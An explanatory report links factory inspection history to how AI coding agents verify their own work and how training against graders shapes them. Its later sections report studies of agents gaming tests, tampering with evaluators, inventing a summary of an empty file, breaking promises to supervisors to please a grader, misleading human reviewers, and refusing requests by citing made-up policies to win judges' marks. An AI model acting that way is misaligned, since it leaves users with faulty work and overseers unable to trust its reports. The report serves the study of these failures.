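# Self-Verification by AI Agents and Reliance on External Graders

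## Inspection, built-in quality and the checks used on AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools such as a terminal or a code editor to carry out a task over many steps. Self-verification is the checking an agent does on its own work before handing it over, such as running a program it wrote or rereading a file it changed. Most agents are also subject to checks that other people set up. Developers reward agents in training when their output passes automated tests, benchmark designers score them with hidden tests, and companies that use agents often add further tests and a human review before the work reaches the customer. A grader is any check outside the agent that determines whether its output is accepted or rewarded.

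Graders catch mistakes, but they may also change how the producer behaves. Specialists in quality management, a discipline that grew up around factory production, have long warned that when another department does the inspection, people on the production line may stop treating quality as their responsibility. It is not obvious that anything similar happens to a language model. The factory case is still the place to start, because engineers and managers there described the concern and developed most of the remedies now available.

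### How inspection became a separate job

*A History of Managing for Quality in the United States-Part 1* (Juran, 1995) is a partly first-hand account. Joseph Juran was an engineer who worked at the Hawthorne plant in Chicago in the 1920s (Suarez, 1992, *Three Experts on Quality Management*), and the most striking figures in the story come from that plant.

In a craft shop, the master inspected the goods before selling them, mostly to neighbours, and so had a large personal stake in their quality. Factories split the old trades into small tasks and hired full-time inspectors, but those inspectors still reported to the production supervisor. Late in the 19th century, Frederick W. Taylor developed scientific management. He thought that supervisors and workers lacked the technical knowledge to plan factory work, so he gave the planning to engineers and left supervisors and workers to carry out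 the plans. Productivity rose remarkably, but quality suffered. To restore the balance, managers moved the inspectors into central inspection departments, each under a chief inspector, despite bitter opposition from the production supervisors.

Juran writes that when defective goods reached a customer, upper managers commonly asked the chief inspector, "Why did you let this get out?" They less often asked the production manager why the production department had made them that way. Over time, people came to believe that the inspection department was responsible for quality.

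At its peak, in about 1928, the Hawthorne Works employed more than 40,000 people, about one in eight of whom (5,200) worked in the quality department. The production departments gave priority instead to meeting schedules, achieving high productivity and keeping up piecework earnings. Most of the measuring instruments were go/no-go gauges, which sort good parts from bad without giving a measurement. A machinist can learn very little from such a gauge about which way a process is drifting.

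Juran's account is fairly weak evidence that inspectors make producers careless. It is one participant's historical observation, and nobody compared similar plants with and without a central inspection department. By his own telling, quality had already slipped under the new emphasis on productivity, and managers created the inspection departments in response. Piecework is another possible cause, since people who earn by the piece have a reason to hurry whether or not an inspector will check their work. The habit of putting output first also extended well beyond Hawthorne. In the Second World War, government contractors won the coveted Army-Navy "E" award for meeting delivery schedules.

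Juran also grants that the system worked tolerably well for a long time. Many American goods earned a good reputation under it, some companies led the world in their product lines, and its faults were no handicap while competitors worked in the same way. Still, the history offers a plausible mechanism, in which managers reward the line for volume and blame someone other than the line for defects. Nobody can tell from this case whether misplacing the blame would do much damage without the rewards for volume.

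### What the critics of inspection still wanted it for

The best-known statement against relying on inspection is the third of the 14 points for management by W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician whose 1950 lectures influenced Japanese industry. In the Deming Institute's wording, it begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality" and calls for building quality into the product in the first place, so that mass inspection is unnecessary. By the time an inspector picks up a part, its quality is already set. Hunter's *Inspection is too late* notes that Deming credited this idea to Harold F. Dodge. Sorting removes bad parts but doesn't change the process that made them. Suarez describes Deming's alternative as a move from detection to prevention, in which managers look for causes in the machines, methods, materials and people and then change those.

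None of this relied on appeals to workers' conscience. Deming attributed 94% of troubles to the system, which is management's responsibility. The figure is his estimate from experience, as quoted by the Deming Institute. In his tenth point, he tells managers to drop slogans demanding zero defects. Juran, in *A History of Managing for Quality in the United States-Part 2*, came to a similar conclusion about the American campaigns of the 1980s that exhorted workers to get it right the first time. He wrote that most quality problems started in managerial and technological processes, and that managers eventually gave up the exhortation.

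Juran instead recommends self-control, which requires that workers know the quality goals, know how the process is actually performing, and have some means of adjusting it when it misses them. Once these conditions are met, a company can also let workers inspect their own output. In Juran's view, this shortens the feedback loop, gives workers a greater sense of "job ownership" and removes the police atmosphere that inspectors create. The feedback argument seems the strongest. *A Brief Tutorial*, a guide to mistake-proofing, explains that an operator who checks every unit may recognise what changed just before a bad one, while an inspector further down the line is unlikely to.

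The people who argued for this still kept a good deal of inspection. Hunter, writing for the Deming Institute, wants inspection to provide data on whether a process has gone out of control or whether a change has helped. Deming derived a cost rule under which a factory should inspect either every item or none. Suppose checking a part costs $1 and fixing the problem later costs $50 if a bad part gets through. Skipping the check costs an average of $50 times the fraction of bad parts, so the factory should check every part if more than 2% are bad and none if fewer are. The rule assumes a stable process with no runaway bad batches. Papadakis, a supervisor of inspection technology, applied it to several manufacturing cases and found that in some of them the process never improved enough to end 100% inspection. Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 3 of 14*, observes that Deming made exceptions for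 products such as integrated circuits, where no one knew how to build the quality in, and that even the best car makers still test every engine before it moves on to assembly.

Cowap and Schoonmaker (1996), in *Operator Certification*, give the most detailed account of self-inspection in practice. They studied three American aerospace firms that trained and authorised machine operators to pass their own parts. At the firm they call Company B, an inspector first checked all of a new operator's work. Once the operator was certified, the audit rate fell to 20%, and each run of seven successful audits lowered it again, through ten levels, to 0.5%. If an operator lost certification, inspectors went back to checking everything. Lavy (1994), in *Integrated Manufacturing Self‐control*, proposes a similar arrangement, in which an auditor samples production lots to rate each worker's performance. Once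 workers inspect their own parts, the inspector's job in both schemes is to assess how well they do it.

Company B also planned for supervisors who pressured operators to pass doubtful parts. Operators certified a part by typing a personal code that their supervisor did not have. If pressured, they could type a different "escape" code, which made the screen show the part as passed but also called an inspector to the area. The designers evidently thought that an operator might know a part was bad and still find it hard to say so.

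Between 1986 and 1992, the number of manufacturing steps open to self-inspection at Company B rose from 75,700 to 319,000. Over the same years, its mechanical inspection staff fell by 44%, and the cases of faulty manufacture that went to its review board fell by about 66%. These are before-and-after figures from a single firm that had also rewritten its work instructions and retrained its people. Operators recorded bad parts themselves, so the count of faults depended partly on their honesty, though the audits give some protection against that. The other two firms add little on this point, because Company A had only just started and Company C had rebuilt its whole production line at the same time. Company B's first attempt, in 1976, had failed. The later one differed in providing adequate instructions, training and measuring tools, which fits Juran's three requirements rather well.

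### One task, from instruction to grader

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains an abridged record of an agent at work that includes all the important stages. The agent was the model GLM-5.2 running in a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and a loop in which to act. The task came from TerminalBench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks for agents.

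The agent's task was to finish a proof that n + m always equals m + n, written in Coq, a language in which a computer checks each step of an argument. The agent had to fill the gaps in the file, compile it and leave the compiled version in place. It read the file, found two placeholders where proof steps should have been, and rewrote the whole proof without them. This was its candidate solution, the first complete answer an agent produces before it checks and revises anything. Luo and colleagues later rebuilt the state of the machine at this point and ran the benchmark's grader on it, and the candidate failed.

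The agent had no access to that verdict. Its self-verification consisted of running the compiler and listing the files. The compiler reported an error on line 13, and the compiled file was missing. The agent worked out that it had applied an assumption in the wrong direction in one half of the proof, replaced the faulty step and compiled again. This time there was no error, and the compiled file was present. The agent then wrote a short hand-off report (the final message in which an agent says what it did and what it checked), stating that the proof was complete and had compiled. The benchmark's grader then ran on the final state and passed it.

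Checking was easier in this example because the instruction itself told the agent to compile. Luo and colleagues give a harder illustrative example, in which the agent had to write a script that waits for a database to start and then runs a command. The agent wrote its own code to read the database's address, and before finishing, it tried an address that spelled out the machine, the port and the database name. The error message showed that the code had mistaken the machine and port for the name. The short instruction did not call for that test, so the agent had to work out where the script was likely to break.

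In many coding tasks, the checks are unit tests. A unit test is a short program that runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The part of the test that specifies the correct result is called the oracle. For a sorting function, the input might be 3, 1, 2 and the oracle 1, 2, 3. Choosing inputs is usually easier than writing the oracle. An agent that misreads the task can put the same mistake into both its code and its oracle, so that the test passes even though the code is wrong. Visible tests are those the agent can run while it works, and held-out tests are tests for the same task that it never sees.

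When a grader runs matters as much as what it measures. In the Coq task, the grader was used only for acceptance. It ran after the agent had finished, too late for its feedback to help, which makes it the closest match to the inspector at the end of the line. A grader can also give feedback during the work. In an example published by Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, one agent writes a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging electric cars. A separate grader opens every web page the brief cites, looks for the quoted words, judges whether they support the claim, and scores the brief against a seven-item checklist. The grader caught a quotation from the wrong kind of company filing, and the writing agent then found the right one. A grader like this resembles a gauge at the workbench, but the agent can rely on it instead of checking its own quotations.

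Graders used in training affect an agent's work less directly. On tasks drawn from a separate pool of 11,806 publicly available terminal jobs, Luo and colleagues had a stronger model take over smaller models' candidate solutions, check them and repair them. They then trained the smaller models on these continuations, keeping only the sessions whose end result passed the task's grader. The grader determined which examples the smaller models learned from, but they never received its verdict during a task. The grader's influence is more direct in outcome-based reinforcement learning, where training makes a model's actions more likely when the finished output passes. The same test script can fill all of these roles at different times, so knowing that "the agent had tests" is of little use without knowing when they ran and who saw the result.

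A grader is also only as good as its design. Baudin writes that automatic circuit-testing equipment gives consistent results, but their relevance depends on the people who programmed it. Anthropic defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance, and mentions a model that found a better solution for the user but failed the evaluation as written.

### Ownership of quality as something one can observe

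"Ownership" suggests an attitude in a factory worker, but for an AI agent it is safer to define it by four behaviours, which can fail separately. The agent chooses suitable checks for its own work, acts on what they show, reports the result accurately, and does all this whether or not someone else will inspect the work.

The agent has to choose a suitable check. The number of checks it runs doesn't show whether it chose well, because almost any command can count as one. Luo and colleagues count a bare file listing as verification that the file exists, which is reasonable for their purpose, but such a check establishes very little. Even compiling is a limited check, because Coq will compile a proof that ends in the command "Admitted", which makes Coq accept the statement without proof.

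An agent also has to keep checking its own work when someone else will check it too, which is the behaviour at issue in the factory worry. Baudin mentions that responsibility gets diluted when a product passes through several inspections, and something similar could happen between an agent and its test suite. One agent's record on one task cannot show whether this happens. Testing for it would require running the same task with and without the outside check, using an agent that had some way of knowing whether the check was present.

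Acting on the result of a check means repairing the fault or, if that fails, not presenting the work as finished. An agent that finds an error but fails to fix it after three attempts shows a lack of skill, while one that finds an error and submits the work anyway shows a lack of ownership. A grader that looks only at the final output gives both the same mark.

Company B's escape code protected accurate reporting. A good hand-off report states which checks the agent ran, what failed and what it left unchecked. An agent that cannot finish a task and says so plainly has reported well, even though most graders would fail it.

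The comparison with workers may fail at several points. Company B's top four certification levels had no measurable effect on its risk or staffing, but they marked personal advancement and operators valued them. An agent has no wage, career or certificate to lose. It also doesn't learn from a reprimand as a machinist does, unless someone includes the incident in later training or in notes the agent will read. So the shift of blame from the production manager to the chief inspector has no direct counterpart for agents. An agent's habits come from training. Some may come from human writing, in which testing is often another team's job, but that is a guess.

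Juran's three requirements carry over more easily. An ambiguous instruction leaves an agent without a clear goal, an agent that cannot run its code has no information about how the code performs, and one that has used up its allotted steps cannot adjust anything. It is only fair to ask whether such an agent could have checked its work before calling it careless. The closest equivalent to Hawthorne's piece rates is the reward a grader gives during training, and what an agent learns depends on what the grader rewards.

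## How training against a grader shapes an agent

Outcome-based reinforcement learning reinforces whatever an agent did in the attempts that passed the grader. It does not reward checking itself, so whether an agent learns to routinely verify its work depends on how often checking turns a failing result into a passing one, and on what other ways the agent had to pass.

### One update, step by step

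A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) used it in *CodeMidas* to train Xiaomi's model MiMo-V2.5 on 5,545 programming tasks. In their set-up, the agent receives a task statement and a codebase from which the researchers have removed some working functionality. It can read files, run commands and edit code for up to 500 turns. The tests stay outside its environment until it has finished. The grader then runs them and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. The agent makes 32 attempts at each task, which differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random.

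The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score, so an attempt with score r gets a credit of r − mean(r). *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a version that also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a step that Ye and colleagues left out. A model produces text one fragment, or token, at a time, and every token in an attempt gets the same credit. Positive credit makes each token more likely in the context where it occurred, and negative credit makes it less likely.

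The table shows an invented group of five attempts. Two pass, so the average is 0.4.

| Attempt | What the agent did with its candidate solution | Score | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tested it, found a fault and repaired it | 1 | +0.6 |
| 2 | Submitted it unchecked | 1 | +0.6 |
| 3 | Tested it, found a fault, failed to repair it and said so | 0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | Submitted it unchecked | 0 | −0.4 |
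| 5 | Tested it, found a fault and reported the work as finished | 0 | −0.4 |

Attempts 1 and 2 earn the same credit, although only the first includes a check. Attempt 3 ends in an honest report but earns the same credit as attempt 5, which ends in a false one. The update makes everything in attempt 3 less likely, including the test that found the fault and the sentence admitting it. In the version Liu and colleagues give, the program also averages over each attempt's length, so it reinforces each token less in a successful attempt with a long stretch of testing than in a short successful one.

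If every attempt in a group passes, or every attempt fails, all the credits are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Ye and colleagues therefore kept only tasks on which a screening model had both passed and failed. The subtraction used to calculate the credits also cancels any part of the score that is equal across the group. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a short proof that a model judge's mark for reasoning adds nothing to the ranking if every attempt receives the same mark.

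### Why outcome rewards can still teach checking

As a hypothetical example, suppose 40% of an agent's candidate solutions would fail the grader, a check finds 60% of those failures, and the agent repairs half of the failures found. Checking then raises the pass rate from 60% to 72%, a gain of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12.

Suppose also that the agent checks its work in half of its attempts. The average score is then 0.66, so attempts with a check receive an average credit of +0.06 and attempts without one receive −0.06. This difference isn't visible in a single attempt, because every pass gets +0.34 and every failure gets −0.66, whether or not the agent checked. Over thousands of attempts, the small difference adds up and checking becomes more common, even if the grader never looks at the checks.

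This only works if the agent already checks some of the time, because training can reinforce only behavior that occurs in the attempts. The incentive also weakens as the agent improves. If 10% of candidates fail instead of 40%, the same check adds only 3 points. Repairs can also do harm. At the 40% failure rate, if checking led the agent to break one in five of its correct candidates, it would lose 12 points (0.6 × 0.2), which would cancel the gain.

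An agent gets no reward for checking a requirement that the grader ignores. Suppose a user asks for an error message that a beginner can understand, but the tests check only the type of error. An agent that rereads and rewrites its message gets the same score as one that doesn't, and uses up steps it might have needed elsewhere. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to keep checking such requirements and, when steps are scarce, some reason to stop.

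The changes in MiMo-V2.5 during training loosely fit this reasoning. The agent ran an average of 2.03 distinct verification commands after its last edit early in training and 2.53 late in training. Its pass rate on 200 separate validation tasks rose from 35.0% to 44.7%. Ye and colleagues also compared attempts at the same task by the same checkpoint, a copy of the model saved at one point in training. The pass rate was 4.2 percentage points higher for attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks than for the others (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6).

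Checking may not have caused that difference. An agent that gets a program working early has time left to test it, so success may lead to checks as well as result from them. A more basic problem is that the count of commands covers only checks run after the final edit, so none of them led to a repair in the code. The count excludes the checks that matter in the 12-point example, which find a fault and prompt a fix. The agent also did more reading and searching before its first edit, with requests rising from 27.2 to 40.1.

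The habit carried over unevenly to other benchmarks. The average number of distinct checks the agent ran after its last edit rose from 2.01 to 2.61 on TerminalBench, but only from 0.93 to 0.99 on ProgramBench, where the agent builds whole programs. An average below one means that in some attempts the agent ran no such check.

These tasks also had unusually careful graders. Ye and colleagues tied each test to a stated requirement, removed assertions that the task statement didn't support, and rejected tasks where a reviewing agent found defects in the tests. With such a grader, an agent that checks its work against the stated requirements usually scores higher. A model trained on about 8,000 tasks without this cleaning and filtering scored lower on all three evaluations than one trained on 3,000 filtered tasks. Ye and colleagues compared only scores, so it is unknown whether training on the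 unfiltered tasks also led to less checking.

### Other ways to pass

Training reinforces anything that raises the pass rate, including shortcuts. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reviews what Qwen-Turbo did on programming tasks taken from real projects. The researchers had already removed later changes from the project histories and blocked network access where a task didn't need it. After this, most shortcuts did not help the model pass. It passed 60% of all attempts, but only 41% of those in which it tampered with the evaluation software. The exception was looking for an existing solution. The model did this in 4.3% of attempts and passed 72% of them, so training would tend to reinforce it.

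The team then trained the model with a monitor that read the full log of each attempt and reduced the reward when it found a known kind of shortcut. Across three versions of the SWE-bench benchmark, the model trained without the monitor used a flagged shortcut to pass in 28.6% of attempts, compared with 0.6% for the model trained with it. Clean passes, meaning those without a flagged shortcut, rose from 40.2% of attempts without the monitor to 60.5% with it. Without the monitor, the test pass rate could keep rising while clean passes fell, so a developer watching only the tests would have thought the model was improving.

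These figures may overstate how well the monitor worked, because the same monitor penalised shortcuts and counted them. If the model learned a shortcut that the monitor didn't recognise, the attempt would count as clean. The team tried to reduce this risk by having a reviewing agent look for new shortcuts between rounds of training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar precaution for another model. A model judge examined submissions that had passed the tests, and any that it classed as successful hacks got zero reward.

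*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) examines whether such habits appear outside the training tasks. It uses "specification gaming" for unintended actions that score well, a concept close to reward hacking that also covers behaviour after training. The study compared openly available versions of four models from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. All four gamed their tasks more often after this training, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

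Two of their settings are directly relevant to whether an agent takes responsibility for the quality of its work. In one, the agent solves a programming problem with a unit test that expects a wrong answer. It sees the expected and actual outputs after each try, and it games the task by submitting code that passes every test, which requires following the incorrect test's expected output instead of the problem statement. In the other, the agent works through a folder of small tasks, one of which is an empty file. It can tell from its instructions that a script will check only that every answer is present and in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for instance, read the script and made up a summary of a nonexistent article. This was a failure of reporting, because the agent had seen that the file was empty.

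Some of the increase reflects skill, since before training, the models sometimes made too little progress on the folder of tasks to game it. The researchers also could not tell whether training had rewarded similar exploits or had only taught a style of reasoning that leads to them.

In the empty-file setting, gaming fell sharply when Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told the agents to skip any task they couldn't solve. The rate dropped below 3% for every frontier model except Grok, where it fell to 7%. A similar option worked less well in the programming problems with a wrong test.

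### Acting on a belief about the grader

Shortcuts leave traces in a log, but an agent that behaves well only because it expects the grader to reward good behaviour is harder to spot. As long as the grader rewards what users want, this agent acts just like one that follows users' wishes directly.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to separate the two. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking because an agent can cater to a grader without exploiting any flaw in it.

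The researchers start with a large set of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and textbooks. In one version of the documents, OpenAI's automated code grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. In the other version, the preferences are reversed. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on each version, with about 4,600 documents for each party's preference. The documents describe only what the grader and users prefer, never how an AI model behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

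Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers measure how often each uses list comprehensions. They take the rate for the copy trained on documents in which the grader prefers loops and subtract it from the other copy's rate. A positive difference means the model follows the grader's preference. When averaging over many tasks, they use log-odds instead of percentages, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

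The documents describe opposing preferences because, in early experiments, they described only one party's preference and the model tended to infer that everyone else shared it. A shift towards the grader's preference could then have been an attempt to please users. Putting the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models may recognise that as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and submitted the code that the user would prefer.

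To test the method where the answer was known, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party, either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method picked out the right party for all three on short Python tasks, but not on the other three sets of tasks, where the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader.

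They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether it was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, fictional EU regulations. When two of those other parties were set against each other, the difference changed little. Later checkpoints may have learned the documents better, but that should have enlarged all the differences, not just those involving the grader.

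In one test of honesty, the agent must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can complete the work only by breaking the promise. One set of documents implied that the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set implied the reverse. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

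The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at about the same rate before the documents, so the 87% doesn't show that the documents taught it to. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty cut the rate to 9%, even though the leadership in the same documents preferred completion. A second task, in which the agent is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern, with a large difference for the late checkpoint and a small one for the early checkpoint.

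Learning to reward hack seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass coding tasks by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues found that this training raised the model's average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. They measured this on a single style choice, whether to use comprehensions or loops, in short Python tasks. For a version of Kimi K2.5 trained in the same way, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b became more strongly reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5, which mildly supports the measure.

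The o3 figures may not apply to the agents people use today, because the checkpoints came from one run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, and OpenAI did not release them as products. The increase also varied by task, and was clear on short Python problems and the broken-promise task but smaller and mixed on agentic coding and moral-dilemma tasks. This may be because models often fail to recall the planted facts in more complicated settings, in which case a small difference is weak evidence about reward-seeking. The researchers also worry that more capable models will notice the changes to their beliefs and hide their real preferences.

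The study did not measure self-verification, so what it implies about checking is an inference. An agent that acts on its beliefs about the grader should check what it expects the grader to check, and check less where it expects no inspection. Such an agent would be poorly suited to an arrangement like Company B's, where audits became rarer as an operator's record improved, because that arrangement saves effort only if the work stays as careful when an audit is unlikely.

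Fu, a practitioner, reports in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* seeing agents reason about which tests an evaluation would probably run, write a couple of easy ones, and declare the task done once those passed. They left edge cases untested and the real requirement unmet. They did not edit tests or insert expected answers into the code, so a monitor looking for reward hacking would have found nothing. Fu gives no counts, and an agent might also stop early because it misjudged the task. The account does show why the number of checks is a poor measure of verification, since these agents had written and run their own tests.

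### Reviewers who read the work

Much of the work that agents do has no test suite, so developers use ratings from people, a reward model trained to predict those ratings, or a language model acting as a judge. Training a model on human ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. These graders may reward work for looking correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, provided early evidence of this with real reviewers. In the question-answering experiment, a model chose one of two answers about a long passage and argued for it. Reviewers had three minutes and could consult the passage. Training raised the share of answers they approved by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model, but barely improved accuracy. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the approval rate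 rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence more convincing.

Their programming experiment needs more careful interpretation because those reviewers could run the code. In a pilot study, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers imitated this by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest unit tests for each problem. Approval rose by 14.3 points, again with little change in correctness, and the share of wrong programs that reviewers accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Many of the wrong programs passed all the tests that reviewers wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. They were also harder to read. Because the training reward was a very small test suite, the result is as much about weak tests as about human judgement.

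Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled reviewers far less often, which suggests that the problem came from the gap between the reward and correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself. The models were small by today's standards, the reviewers were short of time, and the programming result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a later study of RLHF, nevertheless found a similar pattern. After training, the share of responses that received the top rating rose sharply to more than 80%, but misleading language also became more common, including unverified claims and statements that are true but deceptive.

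*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied model judges that score answers against a list of weighted criteria. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. Three more capable models graded the same answers by the same criteria, but their scores were not used in training. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three outside models rejected.

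With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions during training. The judge's scores kept climbing while the outside models' scores levelled off. In a typical error, the judge credited an answer with meeting a two-part criterion when it had met only one part. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

The criteria were incomplete, which caused a problem even with the strong judge. The three outside models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the criteria, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they didn't. About 90% of the criteria's weight was for whether an answer contained something, and under 9% was for whether its claims were true or whether it avoided something unwanted. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 and factual correctness fell by 0.85. Mahmoud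 and colleagues ran each configuration once and show only a correlation between the criteria and the decline in correctness. The worked example would predict this decline, though, because a model would have gained very little by checking its facts before answering and a lot by adding more material.

Models can learn to exploit a judge even when it reasons before giving a mark. Liu and colleagues trained judges to imitate the marks of gpt-oss-120b and then used them to train other models. Judges that gave a mark directly led to ordinary reward hacking, in which the training score rose while gpt-oss-120b's own marks fell. Models trained with reasoning judges earned high marks from gpt-oss-120b as well, but they did so by refusing the request, citing an invented usage policy that it supposedly broke, and adding a self-assessment that called the refusal appropriate. A small Llama model using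 this strategy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark where GPT-4.1 was the usual judge. Because the models learned to use self-assessments to raise their marks, the result is a reason not to reward hand-off reports for how reassuring they sound.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team compared two judges for training a model to build web pages. When the judge looked at source code and screenshots, the model learned to write longer and longer code to raise its score. The team then built a judge that clicked through the page in a live browser and scored what happened, so padding the code couldn't make up for a button that failed. Training with this judge gave better test scores and kept the length of the code stable.

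A model trained against a flawed judge does not necessarily exploit every flaw. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges. The trained models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never the other two. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues more broadly that training tolerates erroneous rewards, so a cheap judge is often sufficient. However, it rates judges by their agreement with a frontier model, which would miss any error that the frontier model shares. Strong judges can share such errors, as the trick that Liu and colleagues found fooled them too.

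*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) helps explain when a judge's errors matter. In 814 training runs, the researchers taught small models to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so a model scored best by answering only when it was more likely to be right than wrong. With a lenient judge that accepted many wrong answers, one model never learned to abstain. It gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when trained with the answer key.

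When the judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, but this had little effect on its answers to new questions. The judge's mistakes about a whole kind of question did spread to other questions of that kind. Among 750 training questions, the model correctly answered twelve about the capitals of former states, and a strict judge rejected eleven of those answers. The model was then tested on questions about such capitals that had not appeared in training, and it refused to answer 98% of those it had got right before training. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused. It still knew these capitals but had learned not to give them, and the change did not show in its accuracy or its overall refusal rate.

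Agent work is very different from answering short factual questions, so it is a guess that checking habits spread in the same way. If they do, an occasional wrong verdict from a grader should do little lasting harm to an agent's self-verification. But a grader that never gives credit for a class of requirements, such as clear error messages or true statements in a report, could teach the agent to stop checking them even on tasks where they matter.

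## What a passed test suite leaves unchecked

A program has to work on every input it may receive, but a test suite tries only a few of them. Suppose an agent must write a function that identifies leap years, and it can see three tests. The correct outputs are "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for 2023. A leap year is divisible by 4, except that a century year must be divisible by 400. A function that checks only for divisibility by 4 passes all three tests but wrongly returns "yes" for 1900.

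There are 2^201 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the 201 years from 1900 to 2100. Three tests fix three of the answers, so 2^198 of the assignments pass, and only one of those is correct. Nobody would write most of the others. The risk comes from those an agent is likely to write because it misunderstood the task or was trying to pass the tests. Adding tests is a slow way to catch rare faults. A program that is wrong on 1% of its inputs still has a 55% chance of passing 59 tests on randomly chosen inputs.

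A researcher can estimate how much a visible test suite misses by running held-out tests on the same program and subtracting the held-out pass rate from the visible pass rate. The table shows this gap for four leap-year functions, with held-out tests for 1900, 2019, 2028 and 2100.

| Function | Visible | Held-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the full rule | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Checks only for divisibility by 4 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
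| Answers "yes" for 2000 and 2024, otherwise "no" | 100% | 75% | 25 points |
| Crashes on every input | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Only someone targeting the tests would write the third function, yet its gap is half that of the honest mistake. Three of the four held-out years are not leap years, so a function that nearly always returns "no" does well on them. The function that crashes has no gap because it fails every test.

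### Features that work only one at a time

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap on 30 programming tasks. The smallest is a JSON parser, about 1,500 lines of code in the reference solution, and the largest is an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests check single features. In a database task, for example, they test joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups separately, while a held-out test may combine all three in one query. The specification given to the agent states that people will combine features in this way, and the reference solution passes both suites.

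The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. An outer program repeatedly called the agent to improve its code and chose which version to continue from. Over about 2,000 runs, every agent came close to a full score on the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. The gap between Claude Code's visible and held-out scores was 43 to 48 points with each of the three search methods the outer program used.

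Larger tasks tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 percentage points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R-squared of 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one.

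Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the number of ways features can interact. Ten features form 45 pairs, while 100 features form 4,950. But the visible suites averaged 53 tests on the short tasks and 54 on the long ones, although the long programs were about nine times as large. The trend may therefore have as much to do with having too few tests as with long tasks. Some of the held-out suites are also small. The SQL database task has only 11 held-out tests, so a single test changes the gap by 9 points.

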